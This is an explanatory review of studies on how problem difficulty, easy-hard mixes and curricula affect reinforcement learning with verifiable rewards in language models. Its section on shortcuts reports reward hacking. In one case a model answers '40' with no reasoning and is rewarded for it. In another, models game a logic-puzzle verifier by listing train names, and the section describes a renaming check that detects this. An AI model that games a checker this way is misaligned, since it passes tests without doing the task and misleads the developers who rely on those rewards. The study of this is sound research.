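*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) argues against training only on hard problems. The study sorted the 7,500 competition-style training problems in MATH by how often the untrained model solved them, then trained three models with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on five benchmarks.

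| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Solved in all eight attempts | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Solved at least once in eight | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Unsolved in one attempt | 34.0 | 42.0 | 19.5 |
| Unsolved in two | 33.3 | 39.2 | 19.4 |
| Unsolved in four | 32.6 | 37.7 | 20.7 |
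| Unsolved in eight | 31.9 | 35.4 | 19.7 |

The study sometimes uses "medium" for problems the model solves in some but not all of its eight attempts, and sometimes for every problem it solves at least once. The table appears to follow the second usage, so the fourth row covers easy and medium problems together. All three models did better when trained on this mixture than on the full dataset. The study presents this as evidence that overly hard problems dilute the learning signal.

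The advantage is 0.5 to 1.0 points, which is too small to support that conclusion. Elsewhere, the study reports an average of 36.7 instead of 37.6 for what appears to be the same full-dataset run of the smallest model, a discrepancy as large as the effect. The results do show that the unsolved problems contributed almost nothing when training included the rest of the dataset.

The poor results of hard-only training are clearer. Training on problems unsolved in eight attempts left the smallest model one point above its starting score and the other two slightly below theirs. The smallest model's exact gain is uncertain, because another table in the study lists the same five scores for its hard-only run that the table with these results lists for the untrained model. In either case, the gain is one point or less.

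For the two Qwen models, accuracy also fell steadily as the definition of "hard" became stricter. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.9 points when trained on problems it had failed once and lost 0.7 points when trained on problems it had failed eight times. The stricter sets contain fewer distinct problems, which may have contributed to the decline.

The unsolved problems became useful once the researchers rewrote them. For example, one problem gives an equation with the constant 2 and asks for a quantity *q*, which is 9/2. The rewritten version states that *q* is 9/2, replaces the 2 with an unknown *z*, and asks for *z*. Training on such reversed problems gave the smallest model an average score of 36.9, about the same as training on the full dataset. Like the hints in QuestA, reversing a problem adds information that makes success more likely, but it requires only the final answer,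 not a written solution.

### Guessed answers and other shortcuts

The same study also trained the smallest model on individual problems, repeating a single problem for the whole run. It used ten easy problems (solved in all eight attempts), ten medium ones and ten hard ones (solved in none of the eight). The table summarizes the results; the untrained model averaged 31.1 in this comparison.

| Problem type | Reward at the start | Average accuracy | Range over ten runs |
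|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70–0.88 | 35.1 | 33.4–36.2 |
| Medium | 0.59–0.81 | 35.5 | 33.9–37.6 |
| Hard | 0.00–0.43 | 32.6 | 26.0–39.8 |

Training on any one of the easy or medium problems improved the model. The starting rewards of the two groups overlap almost completely, which helps explain why their effects were so similar. The model never earned a reward on three of the hard problems, and training on them barely changed it. Its rewards on the other seven ended close to 1, but only four of those runs improved its accuracy on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems on which the untrained model scored 64.0%. The remaining three runs lowered accuracy to 61.8%, 59.2% and 48.0%.

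The best of all 30 runs also used a "hard" problem, but the average reward on it was already 0.43 when training began. In practice it was a medium problem, labeled hard because the model happened to fail all eight attempts at it. At that pass rate, eight failures in a row happen only about 1% of the time.

In one harmful run, the problem was a geometry question whose answer is 40. The model sometimes wrote only "40" in the answer box, with no reasoning, and the checker rewarded it, so GRPO reinforced this behaviour. The average response on the test problems shrank from 511 tokens to 46 over 58 steps, with most of the drop in the first 20. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Responses became shorter before accuracy fell, so a developer tracking response length could have stopped the run early.

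Other harmful problems had different faults. One is to calculate how much a man spent on pills over 14 days. The correct total is $574, but the answer key lists $41, the cost for a single day. A capable model will consistently fail this problem, and training can only reward it for misreading the question. Selecting unsolved problems concentrates such errors. If 1% of a dataset has wrong answer keys and 10% of it is unsolved, up to 10% of the unsolved problems could have wrong keys.

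The study reports that rewards on harmful hard problems often came from shortcuts or faulty reasoning, but it gives no count. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) counted shortcuts on logic puzzles with 20 difficulty levels. Each puzzle describes several trains, and the model must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A model can cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name. The original checker accepts this because the list gives every train the right label. To detect the shortcut, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and check the same answer again, so that a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

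The tested models took a total of 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. These were finished models, including several versions of GPT-5, whose training data and methods are not public. They cheated more on harder puzzles, but this doesn't show that training on harder puzzles taught them to cheat. One small model, GPT-5 nano, accounts for almost three quarters of the shortcuts.

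Helff and colleagues ran one training experiment, using a 7-billion-parameter model and about 500 steps. They varied the checker and kept the difficulty of the puzzles the same. With the original checker, the model began to use shortcuts after about 250 steps. With a checker that renamed the trains, it did not. None of these studies measured whether a harder mix of tasks makes shortcuts more common when the checker stays the same.

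### Forgetting easy problems

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, made sure that their hard problems were learnable. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on all of MATH and removed every problem that the trained model still never solved. They then split the rest by the trained model's pass rate and trained separate copies of the original model on each part. The filtering probably also removes many problems with wrong answer keys, but it requires a complete training run just to choose the data.

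The table shows pass@128 after training, including a partial repeat with a second model.

| Model | Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| | All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| | Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| | Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| | All | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| | Hard | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

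After 512 steps, hard-only training raised Qwen's pass@128 slightly on two of the three test sets, while easy-only training lowered it on all three. The gain on MATH-500 is one problem out of 500, and Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment only once. With Llama, hard-only training lowered pass@128 on two test sets. Hard-only training did better than training on the full dataset with both models, so the evidence that it preserves pass@k is stronger than the evidence that it increases pass@k.

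Reward on the hard training problems barely rose during these runs, so Nguyen and colleagues extended training to 2,048 steps, expecting further gains. Instead, overall pass@128 fell. Average accuracy on MATH-500 also declined, which they interpret as forgetting of easy problems. Pass@128 kept rising on problems that the untrained model had never solved, but losses on other problems outweighed these gains.

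Testing on problems chosen because the untrained model failed them exaggerates this improvement, since the score on them cannot fall. Hard-only training also did better than training on the full dataset, and that comparison largely avoids this bias because both trained models were tested on the same selected problems.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small, more tightly controlled experiment with images of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on data in which some digits were common and others rare, then applied GRPO mostly to the rare ones. Pass@k rose at first, then fell as errors on the common digits increased. When they started from random weights instead, pass@k did not decline.

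They attribute these results to primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. As evidence, they show that reinforcement learning changes a model so little that a linear approximation around its starting weights closely reproduces its outputs. This does not hold for models trained on worked examples. In their account, a model first improves on problems that suit its existing features, while learning harder problems takes larger changes that damage what it has already learned.

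The account is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation for the slow progress. Hard problems produce few rewards and therefore small updates, whatever features the model has. The runs also left out the penalty for moving away from the original model that many GRPO runs include, and this penalty might have reduced forgetting.

### Why the results disagree

The table compares the experiments that trained on hard problems alone. Differences are in percentage points.

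| Study | Definition of "hard" | Training steps | Measure | Against the untrained model | Against all or random problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikus and colleagues, GSM8K | Lowest tenth by pass rate | 1,000 | pass@1 | +34 to +40 | +1 to +5 |
| Li and colleagues (QuestA) | At most one success in eight | 1,000 | pass@k | Higher | Not compared |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | No success in eight | 58 | pass@1 | −2 to +1 | −11 to −1 |
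| Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen | Low pass rate, but solvable after training | 512 | pass@128 | −1 to +1 | +1 to +4 |

Differences in how studies define "hard" explain much of the disagreement, but the number of failed attempts is not enough to compare two studies. At least a third of the GSM8K problems that Pikus and colleagues examined had no more than one success in five attempts, so most of the hardest tenth had probably not been solved in any of the five. Yet during training, a third of the groups of attempts at problems from that tenth contained both correct and incorrect answers. The problems were grade-school level and the models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, so many of the failures must have been near misses. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model fails a competition problem eight times, the problem is more likely to be beyond its ability.

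Pikus and colleagues' hardest tenth therefore behaved more like a set of medium problems. It produced more mixed groups than any other part of the dataset and gave the largest gains. On MATH, the problems that the models sometimes solved provided most of the training signal, and leaving them out lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 11 points. Both results agree with the analysis of mixed groups earlier in this report, although the two papers give opposite advice.

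Training length and group size also matter. The hard-only runs on MATH lasted 58 steps with eight rollouts per problem. Li and colleagues ran QuestA's hard-only comparison for 1,000 steps with 16 rollouts per problem and replaced zero-variance groups, which gave rare successes more chances to appear. Hard-only training was slow even then, so a 58-step run could easily look like a failure. But longer runs are not always better, since Nguyen and colleagues saw pass@128 decline between 512 and 2,048 steps.

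Whether training on easy problems appears to help can depend on whether the metric is pass@1 or pass@k. On MATH, training only on problems that the model always solved raised the pass@1 of the two Qwen models by 2.7 and 6.9 points. In the other two studies that measured pass@k, easy-only training lowered it at large *k*. These results are compatible because a model can become more reliable on familiar problems while losing its rare successes on difficult ones. If a problem's pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, pass@1 on that problem rises by 40 points while pass@128 stays at nearly 100%. If another problem's pass rate drops from 0.02 to zero, pass@1 falls by only 2 points but pass@128 falls by 92.

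No single study varied all of these factors, so their relative importance is uncertain. The graded results on MATH come closest, because they change the definition of "hard" while keeping the model and algorithm fixed. Nguyen and colleagues observed forgetting in runs without any easy problems, but their experiments don't show how many would have been enough to prevent it.

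## Training on easy and hard tasks together

In the experiments above, models often learned slowly from hard problems alone, and in one long run a model lost the ability to solve some problems. Keeping easy tasks in training might fix both issues, and WebGym's claim depends on this. But every task updates the same model, so easy tasks could also hinder learning on hard ones.

### How an easy task can stall a hard one

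In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) described training runs in which a model practises several tasks at once but learns them one at a time, with long plateaus in between. In their smallest example, task A rewards the first of two possible actions and task B rewards the second. The model has one parameter for each task and a third that both tasks share. Raising the shared parameter makes the first action more likely on both tasks, so learning A pushes the model toward the wrong action on B.

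Let *a* = *p*(1 − *p*) for task A's pass rate and *b* the same expression for task B's. With plain updates and equal draws, the two pass rates change at these speeds:

task A: *a*(2*a* − *b*)

task B: *b*(2*b* − *a*)

Suppose the model solves A half the time and B a tenth of the time, so *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.09. A's speed is about +0.10 and B's is −0.006, so the model gets worse at B even though half of its practice is on B. Once A's pass rate reaches 0.95, *a* is only 0.0475 and B can improve again, but its pass rate may have fallen far by then. With A fully learned, B improves about 80 times more slowly at a pass rate of 0.01 than at 0.1, which produces the plateau.

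These plateaus require both interference between tasks and a model that generates its own training data, so that a task it rarely solves gives it little to learn from. When Schaul and colleagues trained the same model on the correct actions instead, the plateaus disappeared even though the tasks still interfered. The plateaus also disappeared when each task had its own parameters. With eight interfering tasks, each plateau lasted much longer than the one before.

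A bias toward hard tasks counteracts the effect in this example. B improves as long as the sampler draws it more than *a*/(2*b*) times as often as A. If A's pass rate is 0.5, the required ratio is 1.4 when B's pass rate is 0.1, 12.6 when it is 0.01, and 125 when it is 0.001. No ratio is enough for a task that the model never solves. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, lowers the required ratio from 12.6 to 2.5 when B's pass rate is 0.01 and groups are large. Schaul and colleagues warn that a curriculum that favours tasks with recent progress makes ray interference worse, because it gives more practice to the task that is already improving faster.

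The tasks in the example conflict by design. Schaul and colleagues stress that tasks can also help each other, and that some systems trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus.

### Mixing easy problems into a hard set

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a language model, testing whether skills from easier problems would help it find its first solutions to hard ones. The idea comes partly from *e3*, one of the two works that WebGym cites for its claim. Setlur is a lead author of both *e3* and *POPE*.

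One experiment used 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The long limit matters because a model that runs out of tokens can fail a problem it could otherwise solve. One copy of the model trained on the hard problems alone, a second on the hard problems plus 256 with a pass rate of about 30%, and a third on the hard problems plus 256 with a pass rate of about 60%.

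The 30% problems sped up early progress on the hard set, measured by pass@32, but progress then levelled off and the run ended below the one that used only hard problems. With the 60% problems, the model solved even fewer of the hard ones. The table shows final results, including a run with about 1,000 easy problems. AIME and HMMT are competitions whose problems were not in the training set.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
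|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |

In a new test, the untrained model had an average pass rate of 0.6% on the hard set, whose problems it had previously failed 128 times. It could therefore solve many of these problems, but only very rarely, which helps explain how the hard-only run made any progress.

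Qu and colleagues attribute the lower scores of the mixed runs to ray interference, but part of the difference may come from less training on the hard problems. In a run of fixed length, an equal mix halves the number of rollouts for each hard problem, and adding 1,000 easy problems cuts it to about a fifth. The larger easy set lowered pass@1 on the hard problems from 8.2% to 2.2% but left pass@16 about the same, which is consistent with less training on those problems. Less training doesn't explain why the first mixed run was ahead early on and then stalled. Interference could explain that, but so could a loss of variety in the model's answers, which lowered pass@k after easy-only training in the experiments described earlier.

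In a smaller experiment, Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem and one easy problem. They used text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to choose easy problems that were either related or unrelated to the hard one. The related and unrelated problems had similar pass rates. The model quickly learned the easy problem in every run. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model then took much longer to learn the hard problem than when it trained on the hard problem alone.

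The paper is inconsistent about the effect of the related problem. According to the main text, it slightly sped up learning, but according to a figure caption, the model needed many more steps than with the hard problem alone. In both accounts, the related problem did less harm than the unrelated one. The experiment shows that an easy task's content can matter as much as its pass rate, but it included too few problems to show how often easy tasks interfere in a large pool.

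Qu and colleagues also tried to counter the effect by training directly for pass@*k*, which acts like a bias toward hard tasks. Larger values of *k* lowered both pass@1 and the number of hard problems solved. When almost every rollout fails, weighting a problem more heavily does little to help the model find a first success.

### Starting from part of a solution

*POPE* makes hard problems easier by adding the beginning of a human-written solution, called a prefix, to the prompt and instructing the model to continue from there. For each problem, Qu and colleagues test several prefix lengths and keep the shortest one that lets the model succeed at least once before this training. If none works, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on equal numbers of hard problems with and without prefixes, but it is never trained to reproduce the prefixes.

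When tested without prefixes, the model trained this way had a pass@1 of 15.5% on the hard set, compared with 13.6% after ordinary hard-only training. The difference in pass@16 was larger, at 42.5% compared with 32.9%. The method improved pass@1 much more when the training run also included easy problems. With 256 easy problems, pass@1 on the hard set was 14.3% with the method and 8.2% without it. With 1,000, it was 14.0% with the method and 2.2% without it.

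Training the model to imitate the written solutions before reinforcement learning worked badly. After imitating full solutions, it scored 2.0% on the hard set, and its AIME score fell from the untrained model's 48.1% to 33.9%. The solutions seem more useful as starting points than as examples to copy, perhaps because people write proofs in a very different style from the model's own reasoning.

Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a prefix helps even when the prefix is gone because the model learns how to finish from a promising intermediate point, and then only has to reach a similar point by itself. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so their attempts with a prefix also revisit steps near the start of the problem. To test this explanation, the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the prefix. As the explanation predicts, the model then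 solved more problems with prefixes but did worse without them.

QuestA, described above, also used partial solutions, but it did no better than ordinary training when it showed half of every solution throughout training. *POPE* kept its prefixes fixed and still succeeded, possibly because they were shorter than QuestA's and because half of the training problems had none. In both methods, the problem with a hint is effectively an easier task that shares most of its solution with the hard one.

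*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) changes the form of the problem instead of its starting point. It takes problems that a model failed in all 64 attempts and rewrites them in formats that limit the possible answers, such as multiple choice. The model solves the rewritten problems more often, and after fine-tuning on its successful answers, it also does better on the originals. Ordinary GRPO on the originals gave little or no improvement.

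### Making solved tasks harder

The same idea can work in reverse, on easy problems. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) starts with problems that a model almost always solves, which rarely give GRPO a group with both correct and incorrect answers.

The researchers ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model 128 times on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. On 2,147 problems, it succeeded in 121 to 127 of the attempts. They took one failed attempt at each of these problems and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. For each problem, they kept the cut from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%. The new training task is to reach the right answer after this bad start.

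| Training problems | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 40.6 |
| All 7,500 | 40.9 |
| 2,147 nearly always solved | 40.7 |
| The same 2,147, starting from a failed attempt | 44.5 |
| 2,147 new problems with pass rates near 50% | 44.0 |
| 2,898 solved in at most 120 of 128 attempts | 41.7 |
| The failed-attempt starts plus these 2,898 | 42.3 |

The nearly solved problems had little effect in their original form, but they were as useful as newly collected problems of medium difficulty when the model started from part of a failed attempt. Cutting every failed attempt halfway through, without measuring any pass rates, worked almost as well (44.3). A small drawback is that the trained model benefits less from a correct beginning, although it recovers better from early mistakes, apparently because it is more inclined to abandon the approach it has started.

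Adding the other 2,898 problems lowered the average from 44.5 to 42.3, even though training on them alone improved the model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the mixture diluted the more useful problems. This resembles the result in *POPE*, except that here the added problems were harder in their original form than the problems they were added to. A drop after adding tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that easy tasks caused it.

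*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of prefix. When one or two of eight rollouts succeed, the method saves the beginning of a successful one and has the model continue from there. When six or seven succeed, it does the same with a failed one. If the continuations succeed too often or too rarely, the trainer adjusts the prefix length to bring the pass rate back toward 50%. For coding agents, it reruns the saved commands to restore the files and environment state, and only the new steps count toward the update.

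On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the method reached the ordinary run's best score in 170 steps instead of 300, and in 66 hours instead of 133. Its best score was 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for ordinary training. A 32-billion-parameter model took 173 hours instead of 268 to come within measurement noise of the ordinary run's best.

In a test on mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model reached its best training score after 211 steps with ordinary training, 186 steps with successful prefixes for mostly failed problems, and 110 steps with both kinds of prefix. Each figure comes from one training run, but the difference suggests that making easy problems harder contributed much of the benefit. The researchers had removed problems with a pass rate of 75% or more before training, so many of the easy problems had probably become easy during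 the run. A sampler could draw these problems less often, whereas this method keeps using them in a harder form.

The method can't help when all eight rollouts fail, because there is no successful attempt to start from. In that case the developer needs an outside solution, as in *POPE*, or an easier related task.

### What happens when a run drops solved tasks

If solved tasks provide little signal, a training run could stop sampling them and spend all its rollouts on the rest. The clearest test of this idea used simulated robots rather than language models. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) trained a single controller on 10 or 50 robot-arm tasks, such as opening a window or pushing an object to a target. They compared their sampler, DRATS, with several others, including a hard-first rule.

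The hard-first rule draws only from the unsolved tasks with the lowest scores and replaces a task once its score passes a threshold. In the set of 10 tasks, when the rule replaced one of the more difficult tasks, performance on that task collapsed. The controller then had to relearn it, so its learning curves rose and fell repeatedly. The same happened on many difficult tasks in the set of 50.

The rule still sampled the solved tasks. Corrado and colleagues gave every task a minimum share of the draws equal to a quarter of its uniform share, or 2.5% in the set of 10, but this was too little for newly learned tasks.

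DRATS also favours tasks with low scores and has the same minimum, but it shifts its draws gradually. It measures the gap *g* between a task's target score and its current score, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and moves toward sampling each task in proportion to

*e*^(*ηg*)

where *η* controls the strength of the bias. With *η* = 2, a solved task gets about one draw for every seven that go to a task with no progress. If performance on the solved task slips, its share rises again. DRATS had the highest average score on both sets, mainly because it did better on the hardest tasks. Sampling hard tasks more often also worked better than sampling uniformly and giving hard tasks more weight in the update.

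The hard-first rule is adapted from a 2024 scheduler by Cho, Park and colleagues. *Hard Tasks First* found that the original scheduler improved performance on the same family of robot tasks. The two results are compatible because the training setups differed. The original kept training on stored attempts, so the controller continued to learn from tasks the scheduler had stopped drawing. It also periodically reset parts of the network. Corrado and colleagues used a method that discards old attempts after each update, and they left out the resets. GRPO usually trains on fresh attempts too, so in this respect language-model training is closer to the version that collapsed.

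In another experiment, Corrado and colleagues used four small mazes of increasing length to separate the effect of transfer between tasks from the effect of how often the sampler picks each task. Every sampler solved the mazes in fewer steps with a shared network than with a separate network for each maze, so practice on one maze helped with the others. The hard-first rule was slow with the shared network because it neglected the easy mazes, which would have helped with the longest one. An easy-first rule was also slow because it reached the longest maze too late. DRATS was fastest with both kinds of network.

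Robot controllers with small networks may forget more readily than large language models, but language models also forgot in the hard-only mathematics runs. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained models that handle images and text on one problem at a time, an extreme case of dropping all other tasks, and found that relearning one problem could suppress abilities the model had gained earlier. None of these studies measured what share of easy tasks a language-model agent needs to avoid forgetting.

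### When easy tasks help hard ones

*POPE* found that training on easy problems can impede learning on hard ones, while Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a model may never learn hard examples without simple ones. These results are compatible because the two studies use "easy" in different senses.

In the proof, short and long chains require the same rule, so progress on short chains carries over to long ones. The easy problems in *POPE* had suitable pass rates, but Qu and colleagues did not select them for using the same method as the hard ones. In the two-problem experiment, interference was weaker when the easy problem was similar to the hard one. The prefixed problems had the most in common with the hard ones and helped most.

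Text similarity only roughly indicates whether two problems share a method. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems on which three small models started with a pass rate below 10%. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of these problems were still below 10% at the end of training, even though the model had sometimes solved them during training. They had GPT-5 write similar problems that needed the same strategy, as well as subproblems whose answers led directly to the original solution. The model they trained on this material learned the subproblems easily but barely improved on the originals.

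One possible reason is that, for these stubborn problems, the gradient update from a correct answer pointed in a very different direction from updates on other problems, including the ones written to resemble them. This suggests that easy tasks were often irrelevant to the hard ones, which is a milder problem than interference. Many of the "correct" answers also came from bad reasoning. In one, the model found the right volume of a solid after describing the solid as a flat square. Little could transfer between such an answer and other problems, and a sampler that favours low pass rates would keep drawing problems of this kind.

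The size of the gap in difficulty also matters. In the multiplication experiments, learning stalled when the mix skipped too many lengths. In *POPE*, the hard problems had an average pass rate of 0.6% and the added problems had pass rates of 30% or 60%, with little in between. The 60% problems helped less than the 30% ones. A prefix fills this gap by creating a version of each hard problem that the model can sometimes solve. The hard-only run in *POPE* still learned, probably because the model already solved some of the hard problems once in a few hundred attempts. The proof, by contrast, concerns examples from which the model learns almost nothing, however many attempts it makes.

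Whether easy problems help depends on what the developer wants to improve. In *POPE*, they hurt scores on the hard set, which measure progress on the training problems themselves. But on the two competitions, which the model had not trained on, adding 256 easy problems raised pass@1 by 7.6 points on AIME and 6.2 on HMMT compared with hard-only training. Qu and colleagues point out that the easy problems were close in difficulty to those competitions. On HMMT, the harder of the two, pass@16 fell from 63.8% with hard-only training to 62.8% with 256 easy problems and 60.1% with 1,000.

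WebGym's claim is about performance on new tasks, so the competition results are more relevant, and they support including easy problems. The run that combined hard problems, prefixes and 1,000 easy problems had the highest pass@1 and pass@16 on both competitions. Its pass@1 on the hard set was slightly higher than that of the ordinary hard-only run.

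## Whether the order of difficulties matters

A curriculum can change both how many tasks of each difficulty the model sees in total (the mix) and when it sees them (the order). If a curriculum does better than a shuffled run with the same mix, the order must be the reason, but if the mixes differ, the mix could also explain the difference. The claim in WebGym allows for either co-training on easy and harder tasks or an earlier easy stage, which assumes that the order is secondary. Many of the experiments that favour curricula can't test this assumption because they change the mix or something else along with the order.

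### Schedules that fade out easy tasks

Parashar, Gui and colleagues introduced E2H Reasoner in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025). The method gradually shifts sampling from easy tasks to hard ones. They sort tasks into four training levels (trivial, easy, medium and hard) and keep a fifth, harder level for testing. Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacked blocks, requires plans of 1, 2, 4 and 6 steps at the training levels and 8 at the test level. Countdown puzzles have two to five numbers in training and six in the test. For MATH, they use the dataset's own five levels.

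One of the two schedules follows a cosine curve. With the levels numbered *k* = 0 to 3, the weight of a level at step *t* of *T* is

α(3 − *k*) + (1 − α)*k*, where α = ½ [1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)]

The run starts with 50% trivial, 33% easy, 17% medium and no hard tasks, and ends with these shares reversed. Since α averages one half, each level gets a quarter of the draws over the whole run. Plain GRPO in this study also draws the four levels equally, so the comparison between them tests only the effect of order.

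The other schedule is Gaussian. It places the levels at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and moves a point *x* along it:

*x* = 3(*t*/*T*)^β, weight = exp(−(*x* − *k*)² / 2σ²)

A small σ concentrates training on one level at a time, and a β below 1 moves training past the easy levels sooner. With both set to 0.5, easy and medium tasks each get 49% of the draws when training is a quarter done. By the halfway point, medium tasks get 77% and easy ones 6%. This schedule also changes the overall mix of tasks. In the Blocksworld run, trivial tasks made up 13% of all draws and medium tasks 36%, instead of 25% each.

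Parashar and colleagues fade out the easy tasks because the model can overfit to them. Easy tasks supply the first rewards, but the model can also earn those rewards with short answers and simple patterns that fail on longer problems. A one-step Blocksworld task offers four possible actions, so a model can guess correctly about a quarter of the time without planning.

The table shows accuracy on the hard level, averaged over three seeds. For the Gaussian schedule, it gives the best of three settings.

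| Task | Model | Untrained | Plain GRPO | One level at a time | Cosine | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 21.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 32.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 | 38.3 | 42.1 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.1 | 18.1 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 41.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 47.9 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 46.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 | 41.7 | 38.7 | 35.7 | 60.7 |
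| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.6 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 48.7 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1 | 22.0 | 28.0 | 34.3 | 32.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 33.4 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 58.9 | 58.2 |

The cosine column shows that order can matter a great deal, though the curriculum sometimes lowers scores. With the same mix as plain GRPO, the cosine schedule raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on hard Blocksworld tasks by 14 points but reduced the other two models' scores to zero. After this training, Llama solved every one-step Blocksworld task and none of the longer ones, which fits the overfitting explanation. On MATH, the schedule raised the Qwen models' scores by 1.3 and 1.5 points. Llama's 12-point gain is less informative because plain GRPO left that model below its untrained score.

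The Gaussian schedule looks much better, partly because the table reports its best setting for each task and model. With β and σ both at 0.5, it did worse than plain GRPO on hard Blocksworld tasks for all three models. The setting that moves away from easy tasks fastest (β = 0.25, σ = 0.75) was more dependable, beating plain GRPO in eight of the nine rows, sometimes narrowly. The study gives inconsistent scores for plain GRPO with Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, 41.7 in one table and 23.6 in another, but the fast setting's 43.5 is higher than both.

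That setting's formula implies that about 85% of draws come from medium and hard tasks, compared with 50% for plain GRPO. The actual share of easy tasks may be higher, since the one Gaussian run with published counts drew more trivial tasks than the formula implies. The most dependable schedule therefore combines easy tasks at the start with a strong overall bias toward harder ones, much as WebGym recommends. A developer would have to train again on the same draws in shuffled order to separate the effect of the order from that of the bias, and Parashar and colleagues report no such run.

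Some runs varied the mix of difficulties without changing the order. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained only on hard Blocksworld tasks, it solved none of them. Adding medium and easy tasks made no difference, but adding trivial ones too, with all levels in random order, raised the score to 21.1%. On Countdown, the model scored 18.1% on hard puzzles whether it trained on all levels or only the hard one. Qwen2.5-3B did best on hard Blocksworld tasks when it trained only on them, scoring 72.4%. After this training, it also scored 48.3% on the eight-step test tasks, compared with 23.2% for the best schedule, but it solved only half of the one-step tasks.

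### What the sample bound assumes

Parashar and colleagues also derive a bound on the number of samples a curriculum needs. The number needed for a stage grows roughly with the inverse square of the error it may leave, so early stages that tolerate larger errors need fewer samples. If each stage needs a fixed fraction of the samples needed for the next, the sample counts form a geometric series. In their numerical example, three stages together need at most 1.77 times as many samples as the last stage alone. The curriculum therefore needs fewer samples than direct training if direct training needs at least 1.8 times as many as the last stage.

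The theorem takes that factor as given, so the proof shows only that a curriculum helps if direct training on hard tasks is inefficient enough. The analysis also assumes a learned value function that is linear in fixed features, whereas GRPO learns no value function. Even with unlimited samples, the error bound includes a term for how much the best behaviour on the earlier tasks differs from the best behaviour on the final one.

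The more serious limitation for the question of order is that the theorem compares a curriculum with direct training on the final task only, not with a random mixture of the same tasks. The experiments also use direct training on the final task as the baseline, and the claimed 2.5- to 3-fold gain in sample efficiency counts only hard samples. All runs used 12,800 samples in total.

### Raising difficulty and answer length together

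The e3 recipe of Setlur and colleagues, which WebGym cites for its claim, adds a third variable, the maximum length of an answer. The recipe is meant to produce a model that keeps improving when it can write longer answers at test time than it could during training.

The first runs used easy mathematics problems with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model trained with 8,000 tokens made the best use of extra length at test time. With 4,000, the model learned to stop early, and with 16,000, training was noisier and gave worse results. The next runs kept the limit at 8,000 and used either easy problems only, easy and medium problems, or equal shares of easy, medium and hard problems. The model trained only on easy problems did best on AIME 2025 with 32,000 tokens at test time, even though AIME problems resemble those in the hard set.

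Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the length limit. Many attempts at hard problems run past 8,000 tokens, and the trainer scores them as failures even if they were on the right track. The model then learns to commit to an answer early instead of searching for as long as hard problems need. If hard problems do harm because the limit is too short for them, the result might not hold with a longer limit.

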